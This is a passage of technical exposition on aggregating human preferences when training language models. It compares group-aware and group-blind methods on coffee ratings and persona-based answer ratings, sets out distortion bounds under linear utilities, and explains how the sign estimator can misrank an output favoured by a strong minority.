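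For coffee, the worst-off group under GLHF got about 93% of the utility it would have got from its best permitted lottery, compared with 78% under NLHF. Serving all four coffees equally often, which requires no training, gave the worst-off group 89%. Both methods that ignored groups raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups, so training with them made the worst-off group worse off.

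In the second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. An even split did much worse here, partly because two of the answers were factually wrong.

These results do not test the theorem, because the simulated users always chose the option they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, where C is also infinite. Brodkey and colleagues also ran the experiments at β = 4, where C is about 2.07. For coffee, GLHF's figure was 1.09 and NLHF's was 1.27, so GLHF's advantage did not depend on error-free choices. For both methods, the observed losses were far below the worst case.

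The coffee ratings came from real people, but the comparisons didn't. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, which they then set aside, and deliberately included groups with unusual tastes. The experiments show that known groups can matter when tastes differ between them, but not how often chatbot users fall into such groups.

### Using features, or only the direction of a majority

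Stronger assumptions about utilities can also give better bounds. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik assume that utilities are linear in an output's embedding (its list of d features) and prove bounds that depend on d but not on the number of outputs or users.

A short argument shows why such a bound is possible. Suppose utilities are never negative and the outputs' embeddings span d dimensions. We can then pick d outputs such that every other embedding is a linear combination of theirs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. No output is worth more to a user than those d outputs together, so a lottery that picks one of them uniformly at random gives every user, on average, at least 1/d of the utility of any output. Its distortion is therefore at most d, even though it ignores users' preferences. This bound is useful if five features explain what people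 want, but it is weak when embeddings have thousands of dimensions, as those of language models often do.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) instead changes how developers fit the scores. The standard fit depends on the size of every win rate. The sign estimator uses only whether people chose the output with the higher score, so with enough data its scores match the majority in each pair as far as possible. In the example with the exponential loss, c beats both a and b, and a beats b. Scores in the order c, a, b match all three majorities, so the estimator would rank a above b even if people rarely compared the two.

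If there is no penalty for leaving the reference model, knowing the correct order of the utilities is enough to find the best policy. *The Sign Estimator* points out that with a penalty, two sets of utilities with the same order can lead to different policies, because the sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter. If utilities are linear in an embedding, finding the direction of the average user's weights is enough, since scaling the weights has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty.

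But majorities don't always favour the output with the higher average utility. They do if users' utility differences for each pair are spread symmetrically around the average difference, because strong preferences on the two sides then balance out. A small minority with strong preferences breaks this symmetry. Suppose the minority who value a at 1 shrinks from 19.9% to 19% in the population that looked like a tie. Every other output then beats a by 50.5% to 49.5%, so the sign estimator ranks a last, although its average utility is still more than twice that of any other output.
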